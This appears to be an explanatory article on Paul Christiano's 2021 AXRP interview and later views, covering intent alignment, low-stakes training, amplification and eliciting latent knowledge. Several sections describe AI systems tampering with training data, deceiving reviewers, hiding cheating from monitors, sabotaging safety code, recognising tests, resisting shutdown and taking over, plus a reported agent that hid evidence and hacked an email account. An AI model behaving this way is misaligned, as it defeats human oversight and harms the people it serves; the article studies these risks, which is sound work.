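# Paul Christiano's AXRP interview with Daniel Filan

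## The interview and what Christiano means by alignment

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want of them. On 2 December 2021, AXRP (2021), the AI X-risk Research Podcast, released an interview of nearly three hours with him as its twelfth episode. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that something permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future. The host, Daniel Filan, talks with researchers about their work and how it might reduce this risk from AI. As of early September 2026, the interview was Christiano's only appearance on Filan's *AXRP*.

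In 2017, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. He then went to OpenAI, where he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, and came to run the team working on aligning language models. He explained in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, that he left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. By the time of the interview he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he founded in 2021. He is now ARC's executive director, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, and sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which he joined in September 2026. He gives his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

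The AI systems Christiano discusses are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Given text or an image, it computes an answer through multiplications and additions that use the weights. Training starts with random weights and needs a training signal, which is a score for each answer, such as how well the network predicted the next word of a real text or how highly a person rated its reply. Gradient descent works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would improve the score, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats. This produces a network that scores well, but nobody chose how it does so internally, and most of Christiano's worries stem from that.

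### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano told Filan that by alignment he means intent alignment, in which the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. He had given this definition three years earlier in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), where he compared an AI, A, to a human assistant doing their best for an operator, H. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or fail to see that H would mind it. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make the assistant misaligned, because the definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or skill.

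In Christiano's example, A goes out to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Teaching A more about fruit and about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano granted that one could defend a broader definition that counts this mistake as a failure of alignment. He preferred the narrow definition because the broad one includes many problems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

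Filan explored how much the narrow definition requires, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An AI is asked to scan a strawberry and place beside it a second one that matches it cell for cell, without wild side effects. Filan asked whether intent alignment requires an AI that shares a person's deepest values, or only one that produces the strawberry and does nothing else. Christiano's answer was close to the second. He wants an AI that broadly tries to understand what he wants and helps him get it, even if it doesn't grasp all the intricacies of his desires or how he would reconcile them. He is concerned with flagrant cases, in which an AI kills people or leaves them without influence. A mundane request is a fair test for such failures. If a system is powerful enough to deliver a strawberry in any number of ways, Christiano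 sees getting it to simply deliver the strawberry as the core of the problem.

The strawberry example leaves out competitiveness, which Christiano cares about more than Yudkowsky does. Any AI can put a strawberry on a plate, so the example gives no reason to ask how an aligned AI compares with its rivals. Christiano wants aligned AI to be about as capable and as cheap as the best unaligned AI. He told Filan he is frightened of a situation in which an algorithm produces outputs that are especially likely both to make money and to lead to disaster, and its owner understands neither fact. An owner who refuses the outputs gives up value that a competitor could gain. An owner who accepts them runs a better company with some chance of catastrophe each year, and the people willing to make that trade end up steering the world. An alignment method that works but costs a great deal would likewise lose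 out to competitors. Christiano had already been calling the cost of insisting on an aligned system an "alignment tax", and *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) set out approaches to lowering it.

Some of his colleagues doubt that the requirement needs to be so strict. By his account, they think people don't want to destroy the world, so they will accept AI that is a little slower or a little dumber and hold off on deploying the rest. Whether they are right depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure. Christiano's recent writing puts more weight on that behavior. His September 2026 statement lists slowing development "as necessary" among the things companies can do, and argues that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. If everyone accepts the same restraint, an aligned system no longer has to match one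 that was built recklessly.

### When is an output optimized for disaster?

Christiano's definition of alignment depends heavily on the word "trying", and Filan questioned whether it applies to a neural network. The word suggests a view of the mind, which he traced to the philosopher David Hume, in which beliefs and desires are separate and only desires move anyone to act. But training just searches for a network that behaves well. The resulting network consists only of numbers, with no guarantee that some represent beliefs and others desires.

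Christiano agreed that "intent" is a shorthand that will probably fit real systems badly. In 2018 he had called his definition "extremely imprecise" for much the same reason, and had warned against the obvious fix of saying that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximize it.

Christiano had two reasons for keeping the shorthand. First, his real target is lower than the definition suggests. He would be happy with a system that isn't trying to do anything bad, including one with no intentions at all. Second, some algorithms clearly do have something like intentions. A program can list possible actions, predict the consequences of each, rank the actions and take the best, and gradient descent might produce a network that works this way. Catastrophe also seems to require something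 similar, since a robot army moving at random would not kill everyone. Some process has to direct a long and very specific sequence of actions, and Christiano wanted a name for that process that did not depend on finding desires inside a network.

His proposal makes optimization relative to an observer. Suppose that a computer outputs a single bit, 0 or 1, that one of the two values will lead to human extinction, and that the observer does not know which. The bit is optimized for extinction, from this observer's point of view, if learning that it is 1 makes the observer think it likelier that 1 is the fatal value:

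P(1 is fatal | output is 1) > P(1 is fatal)

Suppose the observer starts with a 50% probability that 1 is the fatal value. If the computer is tossing a fair coin, seeing a 1 leaves that probability at 50%. If the observer has grounds to think that the program picks the fatal value nine times out of ten, seeing a 1 raises the probability to 90%, and the bit counts as optimized for extinction. With a program that picks the *safe* value nine times out of ten, a 1 would lower it to 10%. The output is evidence about which value is fatal because of how the program chooses, but it has no influence on which value is fatal.

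Two observers with different background knowledge can disagree about the same bit. Filan suggested that both could then be right, and Christiano accepted this because, on his view, there is no fact of the matter beyond what each observer thinks. The observer he has in mind is the algorithm's designer, who wants to write it so that, given everything known at that point, its outputs are not biased toward disaster.

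Filan then looked for a counterexample to the definition. An observer who knows exactly what the system will do, or who is certain that some hellish world is coming, has nothing left to update. There is then no correlation, and the system seems to count as harmless just when things are at their worst. Christiano replied that one can be certain of the outcome without knowing how the system will bring it about. He might not know which packets of data a system will send over the internet, or which packets would be disastrous, and still be confident that the ones it sends will be disastrous. In the one-bit case, an observer who is certain that the program always picks the fatal value still starts at 50% on whether the fatal value is 1. Seeing the program output a 1 raises that to 100%, which is as strong as the correlation can get. If the designer did know which packets were disastrous, the problem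 would be easy, since the designer could block them.

That answers the second half of Filan's challenge better than the first. Someone who knows in advance that the output will be 1, but not what a 1 does, learns nothing from seeing it, so the inequality fails however malign the program is. The natural fix is to take the probabilities from an earlier point, when the designer is still writing the algorithm and has not worked out its output. Christiano's emphasis on the designer's state of knowledge suggests this. The definition states the goal without referring to desires. Its larger limitation is that it does not help *detect* a bad system, because the observer needs grounds for the 90% before applying it.

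It also suits the kind of mind Christiano expects, a "very fragmented, crazy mind" with many belief-like and desire-like parts rather than one coherent set of beliefs and wants. Human minds may be similar, he added. Optimization enters in several places: gradient descent optimizes the weights, the resulting network may itself do some optimizing, and engineers often add an explicit search on top. He sees the job as removing the parts that work against people while keeping the ones that make the system useful.

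### Outer and inner alignment as steps in a plan

Researchers often divide alignment into an outer and an inner problem. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective and nothing else. Filan asked whether Christiano found the division useful, and Christiano said he did, within limits. The division describes one kind of plan, in which researchers first find the objective and then get the system to adopt it, rather than the parts of a machine, so nobody can sort a finished system's faults into outer and inner ones. There are several possible routes to intent alignment, each with its own requirements, and only some of them divide this way. Christiano expected that the eventual solution would not divide at all. He treated outer alignment as a warm-up, worth solving first because its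 problems are clearly necessary to solve and somewhat easier.

Filan offered another way that people divide the problem, which is to first make the AI behave well in the situations it meets in training and testing, then make sure it continues to behave well in new ones. Christiano objected that good behavior in testing is only good behavior on average. He imagined a system that performs well in familiar situations, except that once in every quadrillion decisions it decides to start killing all the humans. A test of a billion decisions would have about one chance in a million of catching this. But a hundred billion copies, each making ten thousand decisions a day, would make a quadrillion decisions daily, so disaster could happen without any change in circumstances. Filan observed that such failures might be missing from the data developers collected but still present in the underlying probabilities,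 and Christiano conceded that the division works better if "new" means anything that did not come up in training.

Christiano has since described a further difficulty with testing. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. While a rare failure in the 2021 example was a matter of luck, a system that can tell a test from real use could fail only in real use, so a longer test would not help.

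### Low stakes and high stakes

In his own research, Christiano most often divided the alignment problem into low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. In a low-stakes setting, no single decision can do great harm. The AI may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but its developers keep retraining it on what happens, and it improves before the damage adds up. Retraining is enough if the objective is good, so the low-stakes half of the problem is roughly outer alignment. In the high-stakes half, the assumption is that people can recognize a catastrophe when they see one, and the problem is how to build a system that never causes one, even in unfamiliar conditions and even very rarely.

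Filan asked why Christiano preferred this split. Christiano answered that his assumption is about the world in which the algorithm will run, where it is impossible to mess things up very fast. Work on outer alignment usually assumes that the system will internalize whatever objective its developers train it on, which is an assumption about the algorithm itself. He compared this to helping oneself to a magical ingredient. Given such an ingredient, researchers will drift toward solutions that rely mostly on it and lose sight of the hard part of the problem without having solved it.

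Christiano had worked this out at more length that April in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), which gives two examples of how the looser framing might have misled him. If he had assumed that models generalize correctly whenever the objective is good, he might not have thought clearly about how they generalize from questions people can check to questions people can't, which he considers a core issue. If he had assumed that models "try" to score well in training, he might have come to rely on rewarding them for very long-term predictions, which he considers basically a dead end.

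The post also makes the idea precise. Let T be the number of decisions the AI takes, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining catches up. The aim is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to stay within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The square root matters because it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If ρk is 1 and we ignore the constant, the shortfall is about 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 units per decision, and about 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per decision. If one decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the total value at stake and the bound guarantees nothing.

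The argument for the bound goes one decision at a time. The loss from a decision is the difference between how things would go if the AI acted well from now on and how they would go if it did what it actually did now and acted well afterwards. These losses add up to exactly the total shortfall, and training can reduce each one directly if the objective measures it correctly. Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent achieves the square-root rate for simple (convex) problems. Training neural networks is not convex, so Christiano relies there on a rougher argument that where gradient descent fails to find the best network, it also holds back the unaligned competitor. He wrote that he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

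The assumption is a little less external than he made it sound to Filan. Christiano notes in the post that it requires all the AI systems in the world to be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. How quickly they could do so depends on their capabilities as well as the world's defenses, so a setting that is low-stakes for one generation of systems may not be for the next.

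AI could still do enormous harm in a low-stakes world if people did not understand what it was doing. Christiano asks his readers to imagine a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. The situation could still deteriorate one piece at a time, without anyone recognizing any single piece as the moment to stop. A reader who later reviewed the post thought that existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem, but the review does not address the case that worried Christiano most, in which people cannot tell whether a decision is good.

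## How AI systems could come to work against people

### Ten bad employees for every person

A world with safeguards can deteriorate in small steps only if something keeps pushing it the wrong way, and Christiano thinks an AI workforce would do that. Filan asked why an AI that doesn't do what people want would be so much worse than a really bad employee today. Christiano thought the comparison was fair, though he suspected some of his colleagues would disagree. The difference he sees is scale, because he expects machines to do virtually all the important cognitive work, as if every living person had ten bad employees. People might still find arrangements that keep the machines from achieving their goals, but they would be in a very weak position, and his best guess was that the machines would succeed.

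How bad that is depends on the AI systems' goals. In the field's standard example, an AI's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, while people want to flourish. The future is then a compromise between the two, and if the AI is much more competent than people, the result may be almost all paper clips. The AI workforce would also include soldiers. Christiano said that unless people are very careful, AI systems will run most of the militaries that matter, so some of the bad employees will be ordered to blow up a city.

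### Two ways training could produce bad motives

Filan asked where terrible motives would come from, given that developers train AI systems to do useful things. Christiano's main answer was that training rewards high scores, and a system may come to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

Christiano imagined an AI that manages warehouse logistics from a data center. Reports on how well the deliveries went are sent back there, and the developers use them for training, perhaps months later, marking one week as good and another as bad. This may produce an AI that cares about deliveries or one that cares about the numbers that reach the data center, because the two behave alike in an ordinary week. The second AI has a motive to tamper with the recorded delivery times and, in the extreme case, to take over all the data sent back.

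Suppose an AI system that handles logistics replaces the reported figures once. People eventually notice, repair the reporting, and add the episode to the training data as an example of very bad behavior. The system might draw the good lesson, which is never to tamper and to concentrate on logistics, but the example also fits a bad lesson, that anyone who tampers must permanently stop people from adding a record of it to the training data. Christiano thought there was a natural sense in which the bad lesson was "the right behavior for the algorithm", since a system that tampers permanently never receives another low score. If the AIs in every data center learned it, they would share an interest in corrupting the data everywhere, and could probably do so permanently by acting together.

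Christiano's other source of bad motives is an arbitrary goal that training never rewarded. A network that loves paper clips, for example, would want future networks to love them too. While people control the training, the best way to bring that about is to do excellent work, so that gradient descent keeps producing networks like it. Such a system doesn't care about logistics figures for their own sake, so once it could defend its data center, it could cut the connection to the outside and look for more computers. If many systems had the same preference, Christiano expected a cascade in which one after another stopped behaving well and grabbed influence. He called this route "radically more speculative" than score-seeking, and more brutal.

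### Why fixing the visible failures may not be enough

Many people expect AI to misbehave in moderate ways before it becomes deadly, which would give everyone time to react. When Filan raised this view, Christiano agreed that there would be early failures and that people would fix them, but he worried about how they would do it.

An employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews can still do a lot of good work, as long as the reviews reward it. Poorly aligned AI could likewise be very valuable for a long time, though it might occasionally fake some numbers, tamper with evidence about its performance, or steal money to pay a contractor to do its job. Suppose its owner reviews it every week, and one week it gets an excellent score by fooling the owner, who finds out a week later. The owner then changes the rule so that a score must still look good after a month. If a later fraud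 takes six months to discover, the owner can extend the period to a year, and eventually to three. A system smart enough to foresee being caught will stop committing any fraud that the owner would discover within that period.

A deception succeeds only if it comes out after the review period ends. Lengthening the review therefore stops every kind of deception that people have already caught. It doesn't stop a deception that never comes out, or one that comes out when people no longer control the scores. A longer review also raises the possible loss under Christiano's low-stakes bound, because the wait for a verdict is about 156 times as long with a three-year review as with a one-week review.

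By this stage, people can check on AI systems only by asking other AI systems, which are also trying to get a good review in three years. All of them would do best by giving themselves perfect reviews forever. Fooling people for a while would only delay the bad scores, so the systems have reason to deceive people permanently or take irreversible control of the scoring.

Filan found it strange that people would do something "so transparently silly" as rely on a patch that predictably leaves the worst outcome open. Christiano replied that it might not look silly. The systems would never have done anything terrible, and it would seem that people would learn within a few years of any harm they could do. Whether that is true is a complicated empirical question, and it could remain unsettled right up to the disaster. Each earlier failure would have had a good fix, and the remaining danger would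 always be longer-term or more elaborate than anything on record. Many people would feel vaguely uneasy about the systemic risk, but the only clear remedy they could ask for would be using less AI, and every developer could answer that someone worse would go ahead anyway.

There may also be no lasting fix to choose instead of the patch. Christiano knew of no plan for keeping AI systems aligned as they became ever more capable. He knew only of ways to cope with the next few systems, and hoped that experience would help with the rest. With many partial remedies in use, it would be hard to tell which ones addressed the underlying problem. His view in 2026 was similar. In the introduction to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Dwarkesh Patel says Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking, the practice of scoring well by cheating, to help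 for the next few generations of models.

Progress on current models has already reassured some specialists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job believing that current strategies would be enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, reports that more capable models were better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This progress is real, but Christiano's argument also predicts it, because measured behavior should improve whether developers are fixing the problem or only reviewing models' behavior for longer.

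If the patches fail, people could in principle take the work back from AI systems. Filan asked why that would be hard, and Christiano gave two reasons. Nothing else would be nearly as efficient as AI, so opting out would take difficult coordination. People also might not know that things were going badly until the systems could stop them from opting out. In a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion human-level AI systems, people might discover that the systems they employed had taken far more than a little money, perhaps even the machinery for hiring anyone else.

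The COVID-19 pandemic made Christiano more pessimistic about how people would respond to AI risk. He had wondered whether humanity had some hidden reserve of competence for emergencies. The pandemic disrupted nearly everyone's life and occupied a huge number of smart people, yet he placed the response around the 25th percentile of what he would have expected. People often answer worries about AI by asking why anyone wouldn't "just" adjust the objective or refuse to deploy a dangerous system. Christiano thought the pandemic should settle that argument, because many steps that would have seemed obvious beforehand never happened. He now found it easy to imagine a couple of years of growing alarm about AI, with "a lot of people yelling", that still ended in failure.

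One pandemic is weak evidence for this, and Christiano himself repeated a friend's comparison of the pandemic to an ink blot in which everyone sees the lesson they expected. Scientists also produced effective vaccines within a year, which looks somewhat like the reserve he found missing. The pandemic better supports the narrower lesson that an obvious remedy can go unused even when many people know about it.

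### Drift or open conflict

In Christiano's default picture, the end would come quietly, as people understood less and less of the world around them and it would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a person who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but finds that nothing ever quite happens. This person doesn't know whom to talk to, can't find out what is going on, and can't hold anyone to account.

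Christiano expects drift because he thinks people won't push back very hard. If people were really unhappy with what badly misaligned machines were doing and tried to turn them off, the machines might refuse, manipulate people into accepting a different course, or fight. Humans would then be a tiny minority that the machines could crush fairly easily.

Christiano also fears that society could drift in a bad direction even if AI is aligned. People are still working out what they want and how they should live together, and AI will change how they argue and think about it. A society that went down a bad path would be content with where it ended up, and nobody outside it could suggest that it try again.

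Christiano had written two earlier versions of the story. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two endings. In the first, which he called going out with a whimper, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, and becomes less able to pursue what it cares about, such as safety. In the second, which he called going out with a bang, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well while that serves their goals, until a shock such as a war sets off a chain of failures. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021) mostly leaves out such hidden goals. Its AI systems pursue the objectives people trained them on, people respond to failures with better monitoring and automated oversight, and the systems eventually take control of the evidence that people rely on. Christiano noted that the society in this story handles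 AI more competently than he expected real society to.

People in the April story already patch their systems. The interview's main addition is the argument about performance reviews, which explains why every patch works on the failures seen so far and why sensible people would keep trusting the method. The logistics example illustrates the danger with a single training example that could teach a system either of two lessons. Christiano also ranks the two sources of bad motives, which the 2019 post had left unranked, and puts score-seeking well ahead. He now says that whether the world ends with a whimper or a bang depends largely on how hard people resist, rather than on what went wrong inside the machines, as in his 2019 account.

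### Would misalignment show itself early?

An AI that cares nothing for people but plans to gain power later has reason to look aligned in the meantime. Some researchers therefore fear that experiments will reveal almost nothing until it is too late. Christiano doubted that every misaligned system would be so patient. Some might settle for an island in the Caribbean instead of waiting for a chance at far more, and others might just find a slightly illicit way to improve their next review. He thought the better argument for pessimism was that people might see such failures and explain them away or say they had fixed the problem, since AI failures are easier for the public to ignore than plane crashes.

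Experiments have since supported what Christiano said about mundane failures. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making the program quit before all the tests had run. The model cheated, and its written reasoning often stated the intention to cheat. When the researchers penalized such statements heavily enough, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating, a small-scale version of the bad lesson from the warehouse example.

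The mundane failures can also lead to worse ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in ordinary chat, but it continued to misbehave when carrying out tasks on its own as an agent. In the experiments, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a remedy called inoculation prompting, largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehavior. Two of the researchers discuss the work and this remedy in Big Technology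 Podcast's *How An AI Model Learned To Be Bad*.

Systems that recognize tests, which Christiano warned of in Toronto, also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often recognized that it was being tested, and this awareness made it act covertly less often, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use. In Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen discusses transcripts in which models reason about their graders and act deceptively in safety reviews.

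So misalignment did appear early, much as Christiano expected. But in the same experiments, some ordinary ways of removing the symptoms left the behavior in place and made it harder to see, which makes early warnings less reassuring. The experiments also come from the easier part of the problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that a person can check a system by reading a transcript and judging it directly, and that the difficulty begins when systems are smarter than their overseers and no such check exists.

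### What Christiano said in Toronto

Christiano returned to these arguments on 9–11 November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, hosted in Toronto by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. As Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he opened by warning of an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Many people might die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep the environment habitable. He said a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

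He still attributed the problem to training that rewards a high score rather than actual help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his main example, from a safety evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in the year. An agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's human maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked a maintainer's email, but it was caught.

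*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also discussed an attack by OpenAI's agents earlier in 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patel interviewed Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the attack, and the interview includes a segment on whether it is the clearest warning shot people will ever get. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the past few months had brought roughly what one might expect to see "shortly before something really bad". In 2021 he had argued that there would probably be warnings. By 2026 he thought they had arrived, and he was concerned about whether anyone could act on them.

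The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, judges that apart from the timing, Christiano now describes much the same world as he might have in 2016. Since the interview, however, Christiano's emphasis has moved from drift toward conflict. In the lectures, as Gibbs reports, he described an AI that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took dramatic action to shut it down, the AI could spread confusion, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether the trouble came from AI or from a government or company abusing it.

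Christiano therefore wants developers to slow down now, before there is an emergency, until they and governments have the means to slow down later. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said. People could keep using AI, but developers would stop training bigger and smarter models for the time being. He named competition between developers as the obstacle, as he had when he spoke to Filan five years earlier. He thinks one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation is that the United States decides further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the key technology. It would then have to continue with something it considers dangerous or stop while its rival carries on.

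## Getting an AI to report what it knows: from amplification to ELK

Every patch in Christiano's story of failure depends on people eventually noticing that something went wrong. His own research in 2021 was about work that people can't assess even when they examine it directly. He distinguishes tasks where a person can tell which of two results is better from tasks where the person hopes the AI will help them decide which is better.

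### What people can judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback suits tasks that people can judge. People compare pairs of attempts, one model learns to predict their judgments, and another learns to produce attempts that the first scores highly. Christiano liked the method because it makes plain its main assumption, that people can identify the better attempt. He suspected that improvements would mostly save human time rather than change anything fundamental.

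How well people can judge an AI's work depends partly on how long they wait. Suppose an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails writes Christiano's. If he grades each draft before it goes out, the AI may know much better than he does which draft will get an answer. Once his friend has replied, he can judge about as well as the AI. He could wait three years and ask how much the emails helped the friendship, but a longer wait gives the AI more room to manipulate what he sees, as with the three-year performance review.

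An infrastructure bill is harder to judge, because even a thousand people reading two drafts might not know which would do more good. More computing power makes it easy to search through drafts, but someone still has to predict which is good. Filan asked whether avoiding catastrophe requires AI to do such tasks. Christiano wasn't sure, since AI might transform the world before it regularly did things beyond human understanding. But he wanted AI to help society cooperate and manage new technologies, and he thought this help would often be hard to judge.

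Filan's research group studies how an AI could infer what people want from what they do. Christiano worries that the AI must separate people's values from their mistakes. Suppose a legislature spends heavily on roads and little on flood defenses. This could mean its members care little about floods or that they underestimated the risk. No data cleanly separates the two explanations, so the AI has to rely on assumptions about how people make mistakes, and Christiano knew of no good set of assumptions. An AI that only imitates people avoids this problem because it copies their mistakes too.

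The best substitute Christiano could offer was to have an AI predict a video of the future under each plan and let people choose the future they liked. The AI would then have reason to improve the video instead of the world. He imagined a terrible future with a nice little village set up in front of the camera.

### Amplification and factored cognition

In amplification, the approach Christiano was perhaps best known for, AI assistants help the human judge. A person first trains a weak AI on tasks that the person can judge alone, then uses copies of it to help supervise the training of a stronger AI. Copies of the stronger AI serve as the assistants in the next round. Two related proposals are debate, in which AI systems argue about the right answer in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which assistants trained in one round help people evaluate harder tasks in the next.

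Christiano is comfortable with a round of training only if the person and the assistants are together at least as smart as the AI they are about to train. The hardest task the final AI can do must therefore break down into tasks that the previous AI could help with, and so on down to pieces that a person can do alone. Ought, a nonprofit that Christiano worked with, used the name "factored cognition" for the hypothesis that any complex task breaks down in this way, though doing it this way may be enormously slower. Searching is an easy case because, if a person can recognize a good answer, enough people trying things will find one.

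The height of the Eiffel Tower, by contrast, can't be worked out by answering a series of simpler questions, because someone has to go and look. Neural networks learn many facts of this kind through gradient descent. A large enough team could find the height by reading all the training data, but this doesn't solve the problem for amplification, which needs subtasks that the trained AI can also do. An AI may know the height without knowing how to find it in an encyclopedia. It can therefore know things that its supervisors can't work out, even with assistants. Christiano regarded factored cognition as a rough upper bound on all three proposals, though he said others might dispute that.

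He still wanted researchers to test how much assistance could help people. For example, people without medical training could supervise an AI on medical questions, and doctors could then grade the answers. This imitates the case he cares about, in which the AI has expertise that no human has.

### Training a manual instead of a network

Christiano's answer to the Eiffel Tower problem was imitative generalization. It searches for a reference manual that helps people predict well, whereas training normally searches for a network that predicts well itself. The manual could include the tower's height, which readers would take on trust.

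He introduced the method in *Learning the prior* (2020). Let Z be a possible manual, x a question and y its known answer. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and how likely y would be if everything in Z were true. A network learns to imitate these judgments, since people could never make enough of them. The search then looks for the manual with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

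where the sum covers every question with a known answer. People use the winning manual on the questions whose answers nobody knows.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, illustrates the first term in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with training photos in which all the huskies are standing on snow. A manual that describes a husky as a big fluffy dog resembling a wolf predicts the labels well, but so does one that identifies huskies by white pixels at the bottom of the picture. Suppose people find the first manual 10,000 times as plausible. Since the two predict equally well, the first scores higher by log 10,000, or about 9.2 with natural logarithms, and people who read it will recognize a husky on grass. Ordinary training doesn't include this term, so a network might well learn to detect snow.

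In 2020 Christiano hoped that this could remove one of the largest conceptual obstacles to amplification and debate. He expected the manual to be far too long to read, perhaps trillions of words, so he proposed that a second network produce parts of it on demand and that amplification or debate help people use them. Barnes saw more problems with text. Gradient descent can't adjust words in small steps as it adjusts weights, and much of what a network knows about images or protein folding may be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. She suggested giving people a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dog ears. People could reject a note labeling part of the network a husky detector if they saw that part respond to snow alone. The notes would still have to be good enough for people to understand everything the network had learned.

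By the time he spoke to Filan, Christiano thought the method was "completely screwed" if the manual was text. A network with a billion weights may contain a simulation that takes a billion numbers to describe, and a text containing them all would be much harder to search for than the weights. Putting a skill into words also makes it much longer. For example, an image model may have learned that a particular kind of curve usually belongs to a book. Having the simulation wouldn't be enough either, because it could give the positions of the atoms without showing where the humans are.

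### People, atoms and the diamond

Christiano had been working on that last difficulty for the three to six months before the interview. More broadly, he wanted to keep an AI's knowledge but discard its goal. He imagined an AI that starts with some facts, derives more from them by fixed rules, and then takes whichever action it has concluded will get its reward button pressed. If its facts are in a language that people understand, training could replace the final step with a report of those facts. People who had followed the AI's first nine deductions would be well placed to check the tenth, and they could use the reported facts to judge which action would be best for them.

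Now suppose the AI models the world as atoms. It can search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but its model contains no humans or happiness. It can still hold a conversation about happiness, because it can predict what people would say. If we ask it whether everyone is happy, it may answer as a person watching the camera would. Choosing plans by that answer would again produce the village in front of the camera.

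In June 2020, a month before *Learning the prior*, Christiano had described the general problem as one of inaccessible information. People can check an AI's predictions of what Alice will say, and so can train it to make better ones, but they can't check its account of what she is thinking. The AXRP interview describes the problem without using that term or its current name, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced that name twelve days after the episode came out.

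In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose video looks best. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor seems to contain this information, since it could hardly forecast the false picture otherwise. The developers add another part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter only on cases that people understand.

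Two different reporters could do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" finds where the predictor's model places the diamond and puts that into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief fools the camera with a screen that no human would notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Training may even favor the simulator, because it matches people's labels even when they are wrong.

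Christiano and colleagues argue that neither amplification nor imitative generalization solves this, even if they otherwise work. With amplification, people and their assistants learn by something like ordinary science, but gradient descent may discover some things with far less computation. Imitative generalization searches directly for the best model of the world, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People using it would then predict the video very well but couldn't tell whether the diamond was in the vault.

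### Rewarding honesty without knowing the answer

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the developers need another way to favor the translator. Christiano's approach was to make the training objective also depend on how a reporter reaches its answers.

Preferring the simpler model favors the translator over the human simulator only until the predictor becomes large enough. Simplicity looked promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the AI's model, while the simulator stays the same size. Translating from solid objects to people is fairly easy, from molecules harder, and from atoms harder still.

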